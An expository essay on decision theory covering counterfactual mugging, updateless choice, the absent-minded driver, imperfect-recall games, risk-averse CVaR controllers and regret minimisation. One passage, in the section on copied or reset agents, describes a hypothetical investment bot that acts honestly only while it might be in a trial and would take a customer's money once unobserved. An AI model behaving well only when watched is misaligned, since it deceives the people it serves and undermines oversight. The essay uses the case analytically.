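In a symmetrical version of the coin toss, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. Someone who would pay after either result gets $9,900 for certain, and someone who would refuse after either gets nothing. This is a good reason to pay in the symmetrical version, but it is weaker support for paying in the original. Someone who knows they would decide the same way after either result can treat paying in the symmetrical version as a sign that they are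 about to get $10,000, whereas nobody who has seen tails in the original can expect anything in return.

### Choosing a policy from an earlier standpoint

An updateless agent evaluates policies by its prior, the probabilities it assigned before observing anything. It picks the policy with the highest expected value and then does what that policy prescribes for what it has seen. It can still respond to information, since a policy can be "stop if the light is red and go if it is green", but it doesn't re-evaluate the policy in light of that information. In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero, so the agent pays even though it can see that the coin landed tails.

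Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what it would be evidence for. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following either theory refuses to pay. Once the agent has taken into account that the coin landed tails, paying neither causes it to get $10,000 nor is evidence that it will.

An agent's decision is the output of some procedure, and a predictor may have to run the same procedure to predict it. Functional decision theory tells the agent to choose as though it were setting the output wherever that procedure runs. The hitchhiker should therefore pay, because the same procedure that makes him pay at home also leads the driver to predict that he will. An agent that follows this rule still won't pay Omega if it first takes into account that the coin landed tails, because the prediction then no longer earns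 it anything. To pay, it must also choose a whole policy from the standpoint it had before the toss.

Gauthier's earlier view gives the same answers as updateless choice as long as the agent really did make a plan.

| Situation | Considering only what is still open | Gauthier's test (1994, for a single plan) | Gauthier's earlier view | Updateless choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The toxin, with the money in the bank | doesn't drink | drinks | drinks | drinks |
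| The hitchhiker, now home | doesn't pay | pays | pays | pays |
| A threat that was the best bet but failed | doesn't carry it out | doesn't carry it out | carries it out | carries it out |
| Omega after tails, having planned to pay | refuses | refuses | pays | pays |
| Omega after tails, without a plan | refuses | refuses | refuses | pays |

Many philosophers find some of these answers incredible. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* reports that William MacAskill considers one kind of recommendation a decisive objection to functional decision theory, and that Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on it, calls it "insane". The essay suggests that the two sides have different projects, and that functional decision theory should be understood as being about commitment. If so, much of the disagreement goes away, because everyone can agree that it is better to be the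 sort of agent that pays Omega. But they still have to say what someone who has made no commitment should do once the coin has landed tails, and Kavka's distinction between reasons to intend and reasons to act is as important as ever to that question.

### What the agent would have resolved

A resolute agent pays because it decided to, while an updateless agent pays because it would have decided to, whether or not it actually did. In the urn example, before the draw the agent preferred to take a certain million, but after drawing a white ball it preferred to gamble. Without a plan, McClennen's agent gambles, while an updateless agent still takes the million. The updateless agent doesn't have to remember any decision, so even the absent-minded driver could choose this way. But it does have to know what it faced at the start. If it forgot what Omega would have paid after heads, it couldn't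 work out that it should pay after tails.

McClennen came close to this view. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* quotes a footnote in which he allows that what an agent would have resolved, if it had considered the matter, may be relevant even if it never resolved anything. Piper argues that his account implies that it is relevant once we stop justifying resolute choice by its payoffs, and compares the result to what Kant would call a law of rationality.

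McClennen's book supports at least two readings of "resolute". Sometimes a resolute agent seems to be one that can commit itself internally, without an external constraint such as a contract. At other times it seems to be one whose choice at a node depends on the larger problem that the node belongs to. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that is resolute only in the first sense refuses to pay because it never had a chance to commit itself, while one that is resolute in the second sense may pay without having made a commitment, as the updateless agent does.

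A sophisticated agent is already dynamically consistent, although LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a solution to dynamic inconsistency. The sophisticated agent predicts that it will refuse to pay after tails, plans accordingly, and refuses. But if it could change how it made decisions before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent has no reason to make such a change, at least by its own prior, which is attractive, especially to someone designing an agent. It is less clear that an agent without this feature is irrational, because its wish to be a different sort of agent doesn't determine what it should do as the agent it is.

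### Which prior, and how soon?

An updateless agent's policy can only be as good as its prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines another predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet one of the two, and your prior probability that it will be No-mega is p. Then a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%.

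An updateless agent that meets Omega knows it hasn't met No-mega, but it can't use this knowledge to reconsider its policy. It has to say that No-mega was always much less likely. Perhaps it was, but two agents with different priors could still act differently, and no amount of shared evidence would bring them to agree. It is also unclear what prior you should use for a deal you had never imagined. You would have to work out what you would have thought about it beforehand, and there may be no fact about that.

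A second problem is that an updateless agent may commit too early. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 1 if only the other swerves, −1 if only it swerves, 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. A driver that waits to see what the other does gives the other a reason to go straight, and so gets −1. If it thinks its commitment to going straight has a 95% chance of making the other swerve, then committing is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If both drivers think this and commit at the same time, they crash. At 80% confidence, committing would be worth −1.2, which is worse than the −1 from waiting, so neither would commit.

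Even thinking about the other driver can be a disadvantage, because a driver that concludes the other won't swerve may have to swerve itself. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before thinking further, when its opinions about the other are least reliable.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it can decide in advance how to respond to anything it might learn, and it can always do what it would have done without knowing. This is right, but the agent still has to decide which information to respond to. If it waits until it has seen everything, others can exploit it as before, so it has to decide beforehand and rely on an early guess.

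Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, accepts part of this. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he says that an agent can't choose its policy at the very beginning, because its initial beliefs won't be good enough to recognise such problems and decide what to do about them. The agent has to think for a while first, and it is hard to say how long. In the more recent *Coherent Care*, he still argues for the appeal of updateless decision theory but doesn't claim that it is perfect.

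One possible compromise is to be updateless about observations, such as how a coin landed, but not about the results of calculations. This agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose some money if Omega bet on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even instead of tossing a coin, because it would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit. That loss seems small if such bets are rare. But in a game of chicken, the agent could still lose to opponents that commit before thinking, since it would work out that they had committed and swerve.

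The agent could instead punish opponents for committing. If it goes straight more than one time in eleven against a driver that has committed to going straight, that driver can expect to do worse than if both had swerved. At that rate the agent expects about −1.8, instead of the −1 it would get by always swerving, so punishing is worthwhile only if other drivers predict it and therefore don't commit. A driver that committed before thinking about what its opponent would do won't have predicted the punishment, and the two will sometimes crash.

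## The absent-minded driver: planning without memory

In the earlier cases, memory mattered because it could help an agent follow its plan. Forgetting can also create the conflict between plan and local choice, even if the agent maximises expected utility and its tastes never change.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the second exit off the highway, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a dangerous area and has a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which has a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this in the bar.

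He can't use backward induction, because he has no way to settle what he does at the second exit separately from what he does at the first. Any plan has to give the same instruction for both. "Leave" gets him 0 and "continue" gets him 1, so without any randomness he never gets home. If he tosses a coin at each exit instead, he gets home a quarter of the time and averages 1.25. More generally, if he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

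4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

### The pull at the exit

Suppose he adopts this plan and comes to an exit. Over many such trips, he would reach the first exit every time and the second two times in three, so three fifths of the exits he reached would be first exits. He therefore believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. If he could now choose a new probability p for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff would be

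3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × [p + 4(1 − p)] = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

Keeping p, the probability of continuing, at 2/3 gives the driver an expected payoff of 1.6, but lowering it to 1/3 gives 1.8. He therefore wants to continue half as often as he planned, although he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and has learned nothing since.

He would do badly if he made a habit of this. A driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would average 1, the same as if he never left the highway. He would also want to revise this new plan at the next exit, because he would believe with probability 3/4 that he was at the first exit and would want to raise his probability of continuing to 1/2. The only plan he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

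### Holding the other exit fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They hold that the driver can determine only what he does at his current exit, so he should assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever he does at this one.

If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so his expected payoff is 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first exit, he has a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of ending up at the motel, for an expected payoff of 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

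No other plan passes this test. If he had planned to continue with probability q, leaving would be worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing (4 − 2q)/(1 + q), which are equal only when q = 2/3. He would want to leave if q were higher and continue if it were lower. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a best plan passes the test in any problem of this kind, and *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, also describes this as a general phenomenon.

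The calculation relies on the belief of 3/5, which comes from counting exits. The driver could instead divide the probability of each possible trip equally among the exits on that trip. He would then put the probability that he was at the first exit at 2/3. Continuing would be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would want to continue for certain. Piccione and Rubinstein don't insist on either method, but they show that the second can cost him money. Suppose a coin toss sends him down a road with one exit or a road with two, and he always continues. If he divides by trips, he believes at any exit that he has an even chance of being on the one-exit road. He will then accept a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on it and costs $1 if he isn't. If someone offers him the bet at every exit, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. If he counted exits, he would put the chance at 1/3 and refuse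 the bet.

The reply also requires a way to randomise. Without one, the driver's best plan is to continue at both exits. When he reaches an exit, he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, even if he treats his choice at the other exit as fixed. If he acted on this, he would leave at the first exit and get 0. If he foresaw this, he would conclude that he must be at the first exit and should continue, which would again give him reason to leave. A resolute driver continues because he planned to, and gets 1.

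Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, maintain that the paradox holds in full in this version, since a rational person may have nothing to randomise with. This seems right, so the argument of Aumann and colleagues removes the conflict only for a driver who can randomise.

### What does his choice settle?

Piccione and Rubinstein also dispute the assumption that the driver should treat his choice at the other exit as fixed. They ask why, if he changes his mind at one exit, he should regard this as an isolated event rather than as evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later.

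They support this with an example in which a computer program chooses for the driver. At each exit he can keep the program or replace it with one that continues with some other probability from then on, so here his choice does control the later exit. If the original program continues with probability 2/3, and he assumes that he kept it at any earlier exit, he will want to replace it with any program whose probability is lower but above zero.

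The driver might instead treat his choice as settling what he does at every exit, including any he has already passed. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, associate this view with evidential decision theory, because choosing one way now is evidence that he chose the same way before. They associate holding his choice at the other exit fixed with causal decision theory. The table shows what the driver expects at an exit after planning to continue with probability 2/3, and which plan he would never want to revise.

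| What he takes his choice to settle | Value of continuing with probability p | Stable plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This exit only | 1.6, whatever p is | continue with probability 2/3 |
| This exit and any later one | 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p² | continue with probability 4/9 |
| Every exit on the trip | 4p − 3p² | continue with probability 2/3 |

The driver wants to abandon his best plan only if he assumes that his choice determines what he does at the later exit but not what he did at the earlier one. The similarity of the exits is hard to use as a justification, because it would apply equally to an exit he has passed. The assumption makes more sense in the computer example, because a new program will run at later exits and can't have run at earlier ones. But a driver who switches to 1/3 for this reason will switch at the first exit on every trip, and will average 1 instead of 4/3. To get 4/3,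 he has to keep the original program even when replacing it looks better, as a resolute chooser would.

Another critic, Itzhak Gilboa, changes the problem by treating the driver as two agents. Either may come to an exit first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. In the equilibrium where both use the same probability, they continue with probability 2/3. There is also an equilibrium in which one always leaves and the other always continues, with an average payoff of 2. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the original driver can't achieve this, because he would need to know which of the two agents he was.

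Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, conclude instead that the driver should continue with probability of about 0.53. Their driver is uncertain about both his final destination and the time. Seeing an exit tells him that he hasn't already turned off at the first one, so he gives less weight to trips that end there. If he considers the two times equally likely beforehand, his expected payoff after seeing an exit is 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about 0.53. Milano and Perea argue that only this answer protects him from a series of bets that guarantees a loss, and that it is time consistent despite appearances. Without such bets, though, he would average about 1.28 per trip, compared with 1.33 if he followed the plan he made in the bar.

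Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they think there are several reasonable ways to analyse the driver's situation at the exit. They don't claim to have resolved the paradox.

### Why perfect recall removes the conflict

If the driver could remember whether he had passed an exit, he would plan to continue at the first and leave at the second. He would get a payoff of 4, and at each exit he would want to do what he had planned.

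More generally, if an agent maximises expected utility, has stable preferences and has perfect recall, a plan that is best at the start is still best at every node the agent reaches by following it. The agent doesn't need to be resolute, because it never prefers to depart from the plan.

The proof depends on two facts. First, for an expected utility maximiser, any improvement to one branch of a plan improves the whole plan, which is also why such an agent has no reason to avoid free information. Second, with perfect recall, what the agent knows at a node includes all its own earlier choices, so it can change what it does from there on without changing how likely it was to get there or what it does on other branches. If it could find an improvement at the node, it could have included it in the original plan, so that plan wouldn't have been the best one.

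The driver lacks the second of these, because changing his instruction for "an exit" changes what he does at two points on the same road. The agent in the Allais gamble remembers everything but doesn't maximise expected utility. The potential addict and the tempted agent also remember everything, but their preferences change.

An agent can have a similar conflict without confusing two points on the same path. Suppose it learns how a coin landed but will have forgotten by the time it makes a later choice. Its plan for that choice has to work for both heads and tails. Once it sees heads, it would like to change the plan to suit heads. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to an officer who can see the battlefield but can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery. He may still be able to send an order to fire. In the same way, someone who can't memorise a long report may be able to remember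 what they decided after reading it.

### Rolling the dice once or at every exit

An agent can randomise in a decision tree in two ways. It can roll dice once at the start to pick a complete plan, or it can roll them at each choice. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that an agent with perfect recall can use either method to produce any outcome probabilities it can produce with the other.

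The theorem fails for the driver. If he rolls the dice in the bar, he can only choose between a plan to leave at any exit he reaches and a plan to continue past both. Neither plan gets him home, and he averages at most 1. To average 4/3, he has to roll separately at each exit.

In a different problem, randomizing once would be better than randomizing at each choice. Tewolde and colleagues describe a football player who picks a side for her penalty kick before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. Her shot can succeed only if the two choices match. If she tosses a coin each time, they differ half the time. Using a single toss for both choices would make them match and still keep the goalkeeper from predicting her shot, but she would have to remember the result, and she can't.

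An expected utility maximiser with perfect recall never does better by randomising than by following the best definite plan. The absent-minded driver does better by randomising, because he can then act differently at two exits he can't tell apart.

### What the driver still remembers

Memory would remove the driver's conflict, because he would know which exit he was at. The potential addict would still have a contrary preference, so memory can only provide the means to follow a plan.

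At an exit, the driver doesn't know what he has done, but he may remember what he planned in the bar. Remembering the plan is all he needs to be resolute when he has no dice, or when someone offers him a different program. He could also work the plan out again from the payoffs, as an updateless agent would.

Remembering the plan also helps when the driver has no incentive to deviate from it. Tewolde and colleagues discuss a longer highway on which only the third exit has a nonzero payoff, which is 6. Suppose the driver has planned to leave at every exit. When he reaches one, he knows it must be the first. Continuing this once would only take him to the second exit, where he would leave and get 0. His plan therefore passes the test that Aumann and colleagues propose, although its expected payoff is 0. The best plan, continuing with probability 2/3, also passes and has an expected payoff of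 8/9. At an exit, he can't tell from the test alone which of these plans to follow, but he can if he remembers which one he chose.

### Agents that people copy or reset

Recent work on these problems has a practical motive, since even a machine with plenty of storage may not remember everything. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons. Users may run many copies of the same agent, none of which knows what the others have done. Privacy rules may require an agent to delete what it has learned about someone. Developers may also test an agent in simulations that it won't remember later.

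In one of their examples, a company puts a recommendation system on many people's phones, where each copy has to act alone for a day. If the company gives every copy the same definite instruction, all the users see the same content and the company learns very little. It does better with a shared plan that tells each copy to randomise, which the copies can follow without sharing any memories. Randomising helps the company for much the same reason that it helps the driver.

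Finding the best plan for such an agent can be very hard. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even for trees three moves deep in which the agent can't tell any of its choice nodes apart. The difficulty arises because the same probability can apply at several points on a path, so the expected payoff can contain powers and products of the probabilities, as in the driver's payoff, 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues show that one can turn any polynomial into a problem of this kind, so finding the best plan is as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

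It is easier to find a plan that is stable when the agent holds its other choices fixed, as Aumann and colleagues recommend. No small change in such a plan's probabilities gives a first-order improvement, so an algorithm can look for one by repeatedly making small improvements. The 2023 paper shows that this is still hard in the worst case at very high precision. It is CLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of searches for such points, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The problem is CLS-complete, or exactly as hard as that class, when there is an easily computed lower limit on the probability of any situation the agent reaches at all. Tewolde and colleagues show that polynomial time is enough at coarser precision if the algorithm measures improvements from the start of the problem.

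Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested algorithms on 61 problems, some with millions of nodes. In one type, an agent searches for suitable candidates but must forget the unsuitable ones it has checked, like someone playing Battleship who can't remember their misses. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28% of the problems. Methods that look for stable plans handled much larger problems. The best results came from regret matching, which gives each action a probability proportional to how much better the agent would have done so far by taking it. On a selection of the problems where the solver had established the best value, all these methods reached it. But the researchers constructed a case in which the methods settle on a stable plan that is arbitrarily worse than the best one, so the good results may depend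 on the problems tested.

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure what an agent loses by forgetting as the best payoff it could get with perfect recall divided by the best it can get without it. For the driver, the ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. It can be much larger, as when a man has to choose L for the first half of a series of rounds and R for the second half, but someone resets his memory after each round. He would always succeed if he could remember the earlier rounds, but without memory he can do no better than toss a coin each time, so over ten rounds he succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If a single agent never confuses two points on the same path and its problem involves no chance events, perfect recall does not raise the best payoff it can get.

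When other people are involved, a better memory can make an agent worse off. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that a customer first tries out and then trusts with her money. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it has a reason to behave honestly throughout, because the customer might catch it cheating during the trial. If it can tell, it will behave well until it has her money and then take it. She foresees this and doesn't invest, so both are worse off. This bot has the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker, and forgetting solves it without making the bot act against its preferences. A bot with a perfect memory could earn the same trust by being resolute, if the customer could tell it would keep to its plan.

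## A risk-averse controller that remembers its running loss

Unlike the absent-minded driver, who has to plan around what he will forget, a program that manages a portfolio or steers a vehicle can keep whatever record its designers want. For one common way of avoiding risk, the program only needs to store a single number, its running loss, to follow a plan it would reject if it judged the remaining options afresh.

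### Averaging the worst half

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of a chosen fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst. At 50% it is the average of the worst half, and at 100% it is the ordinary average. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe it as a gold standard in banking regulation. They recommend risk-averse objectives wherever a mistake could be disastrous. For example, a program looking for the shortest surgical path to an organ should avoid paths close to an artery.

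For a loss X and the worst half of outcomes, the formula is

CVaR(X) = min over t of [t + 2 × E(max(X − t, 0))],

where E is the expected value. (For the worst 10%, the 2 becomes a 10.) The best threshold t is a median of the possible losses. The second term is then the average excess over t within the worst half, and adding t gives the average loss in that half.

Suppose a controller first loses 0 or 10, with equal chance. It then chooses between a sure loss of 3 and a gamble with an equal chance of losing 0 or 5. Its objective is to minimize the CVaR of its total loss at the 50% level.

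If the first loss is 0, the total can't exceed 5, so the worst half of cases is exactly those where the first loss is 10. Therefore, only the controller's choices after losing 10 affect its CVaR.

| Choice after a loss of 10 | Possible totals | CVaR of the total, from the start | CVaR of the remaining loss, judged afresh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure loss of 3 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Gamble | 10 or 15 | 12.5 | 5 |

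The best initial plan is to gamble after a loss of 10. But a controller that reaches that node and applies the same measure only to future losses considers just the worst half of the gamble, a loss of 5, and so prefers a sure loss of 3. A naive controller plans to gamble but then takes the sure loss. A sophisticated controller foresees this and would accept an extra loss of up to 0.5 at the start to bind itself to the gamble. A resolute controller gambles as planned without incurring that extra loss.

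This controller plans to gamble and later prefers to play safe, the reverse of the agent in the Allais gamble. The cause is the same, because CVaR at 50% is a special case of the risk-weighted formula, with r(p) equal to 0 up to p = 1/2 and to 2p − 1 above it.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, describe a similar conflict for an agent that maximizes CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. The agent has a 90% chance of getting 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a node where it chooses between 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2. From the start, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and the plan to take 0 has a CVaR of 0. At the node, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so the agent abandons the plan to gamble and takes 0.

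### Storing what is left of the threshold

Suppose the controller fixes t at 10 before the first loss. It then only has to minimise the average amount by which its total loss exceeds 10. This is an ordinary expected value, so backward induction works and the controller never has a reason to depart from its plan. It subtracts each loss from the threshold, and the remainder, its allowance, is how much more it can lose before its total loss exceeds 10.

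With an allowance of s, the sure loss exceeds the allowance by max(3 − s, 0), and the gamble exceeds it on average by half of max(−s, 0) plus half of max(5 − s, 0). The controller picks the option with the smaller average excess, so it gambles if the allowance is below 1, takes the sure loss if it is between 1 and 5, and can do either if it is 5 or more. After a loss of 10, the allowance is 0. The sure loss would exceed it by 3 and the gamble by 2.5 on average, so the controller gambles.

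To find the right threshold, the designer works out the lowest average excess the controller can achieve for each t, doubles it and adds t. The result is 13.5 for t = 2, 12.5 for any t from 3 to 10, and 13 for t = 12, so any threshold from 3 to 10 will do. Once the designer has chosen one, the controller doesn't need to remember its plan or know that the first loss could have been 0. It uses only the difference between the running loss and the threshold, so it doesn't have to store them separately.

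Bäuerle and Ott (2011) prove this in general in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*. Average value at risk is another name for CVaR. In a Markov decision process, the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action taken. A controller that minimises expected cost needs to know only the current state. One that minimises CVaR may also need to know something about its history, but Bäuerle and Ott show that the current state and the allowance are always enough.

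Their proof follows the same steps as the example. CVaR is a minimum over thresholds, and the controller minimizes it over policies, so the order of the two minimums doesn't matter. For a fixed threshold, choosing a policy is an ordinary decision process whose state includes the allowance. If costs are discounted by a factor β per step, an allowance of s becomes (s − c)/β after a cost of c, because the remaining allowance covers more of the discounted costs to come. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces its central technique, adding a summary of the past to the state, back to at least 1977.

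Bäuerle and Ott illustrate the method with a gambler who has 5 units of capital and five bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. If she averages over nearly all outcomes, she should bet everything each time, ending up with either 160 or nothing. If she considers only the worst 2.5% of outcomes, she should never bet. If she considers about the worst 51%, the best policy leaves her with 12.31 on average in those cases, while betting everything would leave her with nothing. Finding such a policy can take a lot of computing, because one has to solve a separate decision process for every threshold one tries, and the results can have several local minimums.

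### Learning to follow the plan

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, have adopted this technique. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which calls the stored number a "stock", explains that a program needs it because CVaR depends on the whole distribution of results as seen from the start. To keep to its initial objective, the program has to account for how its current action will affect that distribution. Researchers have also extended the idea to spectral risk measures, a broader family that includes CVaR, and *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses these measures to train agents. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) likewise adds the accumulated cost to the state.

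*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that once the threshold is fixed, randomising can't improve on the best deterministic policy, because the expected excess is linear in the probability of each action. The absent-minded driver gained by randomising because he couldn't tell two exits apart. This controller has access to its state and its allowance, which it can recompute from an ordinary record of what has happened.

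However, the allowance makes learning harder. A program finds out only at the end of a run how far its total loss exceeded the threshold, so it gets little feedback along the way. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) proposes spreading this signal over the run. One standard learning method also gives zero weight to runs that turn out better than the worst fraction, a problem that *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) calls "blindness to success". In the example, a program trained this way would learn nothing about what to do after a first loss of 0. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* itself deals with problems in which the program receives a single reward when it decides to stop. Nothing accumulates before then, so the program needs no running total.

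### Adjusting the level of risk instead

A controller can also store and update the fraction of outcomes it averages over. After a loss of 10 in the example, every remaining outcome belongs to the worst half of the original problem, so that fraction rises from 50% to 100%. CVaR at 100% is the ordinary average, and the gamble's average loss of 2.5 is better than the sure loss of 3. Gagne and Dayan use this adjustment to keep an agent to its initial plan.

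The adjustment makes the agent bolder after bad luck and more cautious after good luck. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) describe an agent that starts at a level of 30% and faces a 5% chance of dying at each step. Its level falls to about 26% after it survives one step and about 22% after two, because earlier deaths have used up part of the worst 30%. In a simulated walk past a lava pit, such an agent takes a fairly risky route at first and stays further from the pit towards the end.

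The risk level is convenient because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the running total may have no limit. But a well-known algorithm that uses the risk level sometimes returns the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand explain that the algorithm chooses how to update the level separately at each step, and these choices may not combine into one consistent assessment of the policy. They also construct a problem in which no single policy on states and risk levels is optimal for every initial level. They advise engineers to train a policy for the initial level they want.

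A controller can avoid the conflict by using a different objective, nested CVaR, which applies the measure to the last step, then to the step before it using that result, and so on back to the start. In the example, nested CVaR values the plan to gamble at 15 and the plan to take the 3 at 13, so the controller plans to take the 3 and does. Nested CVaR is dynamically consistent and needs no memory of past losses, but a long series of small risks can make the agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan describe a case in which it accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5.

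### Precommitted and equilibrium policies

In control theory, a "precommitted" policy is the policy judged best at the start and carried out without revision. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which concerns a shareholder whose discounting isn't exponential, says that following such a policy takes "self-control or some commitment device". Only the commitment device is precommitment in the sense used so far, and self-control is closer to resolute choice. The mathematics is the same for both because it specifies what the shareholder does, not what keeps him to it.

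A sophisticated chooser follows an equilibrium policy, which in the example means taking the sure 3 and accepting a CVaR of 13.

*Here, there and everywhere* (2026) compares equilibrium and naive policies for a controller whose target depends on its state. At every moment, the naive controller treats its current state as a fixed target for the rest of the run. It exerts more control at first than the equilibrium controller, and its expected cost is higher whenever the penalty for missing the target is positive. The gap widens as the penalty grows. Neither controller can beat a precommitted one when measured from the start, because the precommitted policy is defined as the best by that measure.

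Programs can also try to learn an equilibrium by trial and error, but an equilibrium is harder to find than an ordinary optimum because the best action now depends on what the program's later selves will do. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria in continuous time as very limited.

### Jaffray's algorithm

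In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998), Jean-Yves Jaffray looks for something between dictatorship by the first self and no cooperation at all. Choosing the best plan at the start can mean comparing an unmanageable number of plans. Sticking to it requires later selves to obey decisions they no longer consider best, which Jaffray doubts people can do. He thinks the selves might cooperate to some extent, because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

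The goal they share is to avoid a dominated strategy. The least they could do is refuse any move that belongs to no undominated strategy. This is enough to prevent money pumps and to stop them from paying to avoid information. But Jaffray shows that moves taken from different undominated strategies can still combine into a dominated one, so he proposes a procedure that keeps track of which moves belong together:

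1. Pick several sets of positive weights for the possible events, as if they were probabilities.
2. For each set, use backward induction to find the strategy with the highest weighted average gain. Nothing dominates this strategy, since anything that did would have a higher average.
3. Starting from the last choices, let the self at each node pick the continuation it likes best from these strategies, using its own attitude to risk.
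4. At each earlier node, let that self choose only among continuations that are part of a single strategy from step 2.

In a more realistic version, each self accepts a continuation only if, by its own measure, that continuation is at most a fixed amount worse than the best one it could secure. This version can fail because every strategy on the list may be unacceptable to at least one self.

After losing 10, the controller in the example values the gamble at 5 and the sure loss at 3, so it would follow the plan to gamble only if it tolerated a sacrifice of 2. Otherwise, the procedure can select the sure loss, which is also undominated but has a CVaR of 13. If the controller could instead pay 0.4 at the start to bind itself to the gamble, its CVaR would be 12.9, but the procedure rules this out because gambling without paying would be better in every event. An agent that can't rely on its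 later selves may therefore do better, by its own initial measure, with a dominated strategy.

A controller that stores its allowance doesn't need this kind of cooperation. At each step it chooses the action that minimises the expected excess, which is the action the plan prescribes.

### Regret and the options already given up

A regret-minimising agent's ability to act on its plan depends on whether it still counts the options it has given up. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives the example of a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering cupcakes. The fall broke either one cupcake, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client won't.

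| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot does not know how likely each case is, so it minimises its largest regret, as the agent in Verbeek's example does, and therefore checks the box.

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, apply this rule to a student whose exam in two days may be easy or hard. The following payoffs fit their conditions.

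| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret, counting all three plans | Largest regret, counting only the last two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study both days | 0 | 6 | 5 | |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

On the first day, she plans to play and then study. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that option from the comparison, she plays again. If she keeps it, she studies as planned, because if she played again and the exam was hard, she would regret missing the 6 she could have had by studying on both days.

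Verbeek argued that a regret minimiser should count its forgone options. Halpern and Leung prove that if a regret minimiser always counts them and learns nothing new along the way, its preferences never reverse. They also show that an agent that ignores its forgone options can't always follow the best plan, because two decision trees with different best plans can be identical from some node onwards.

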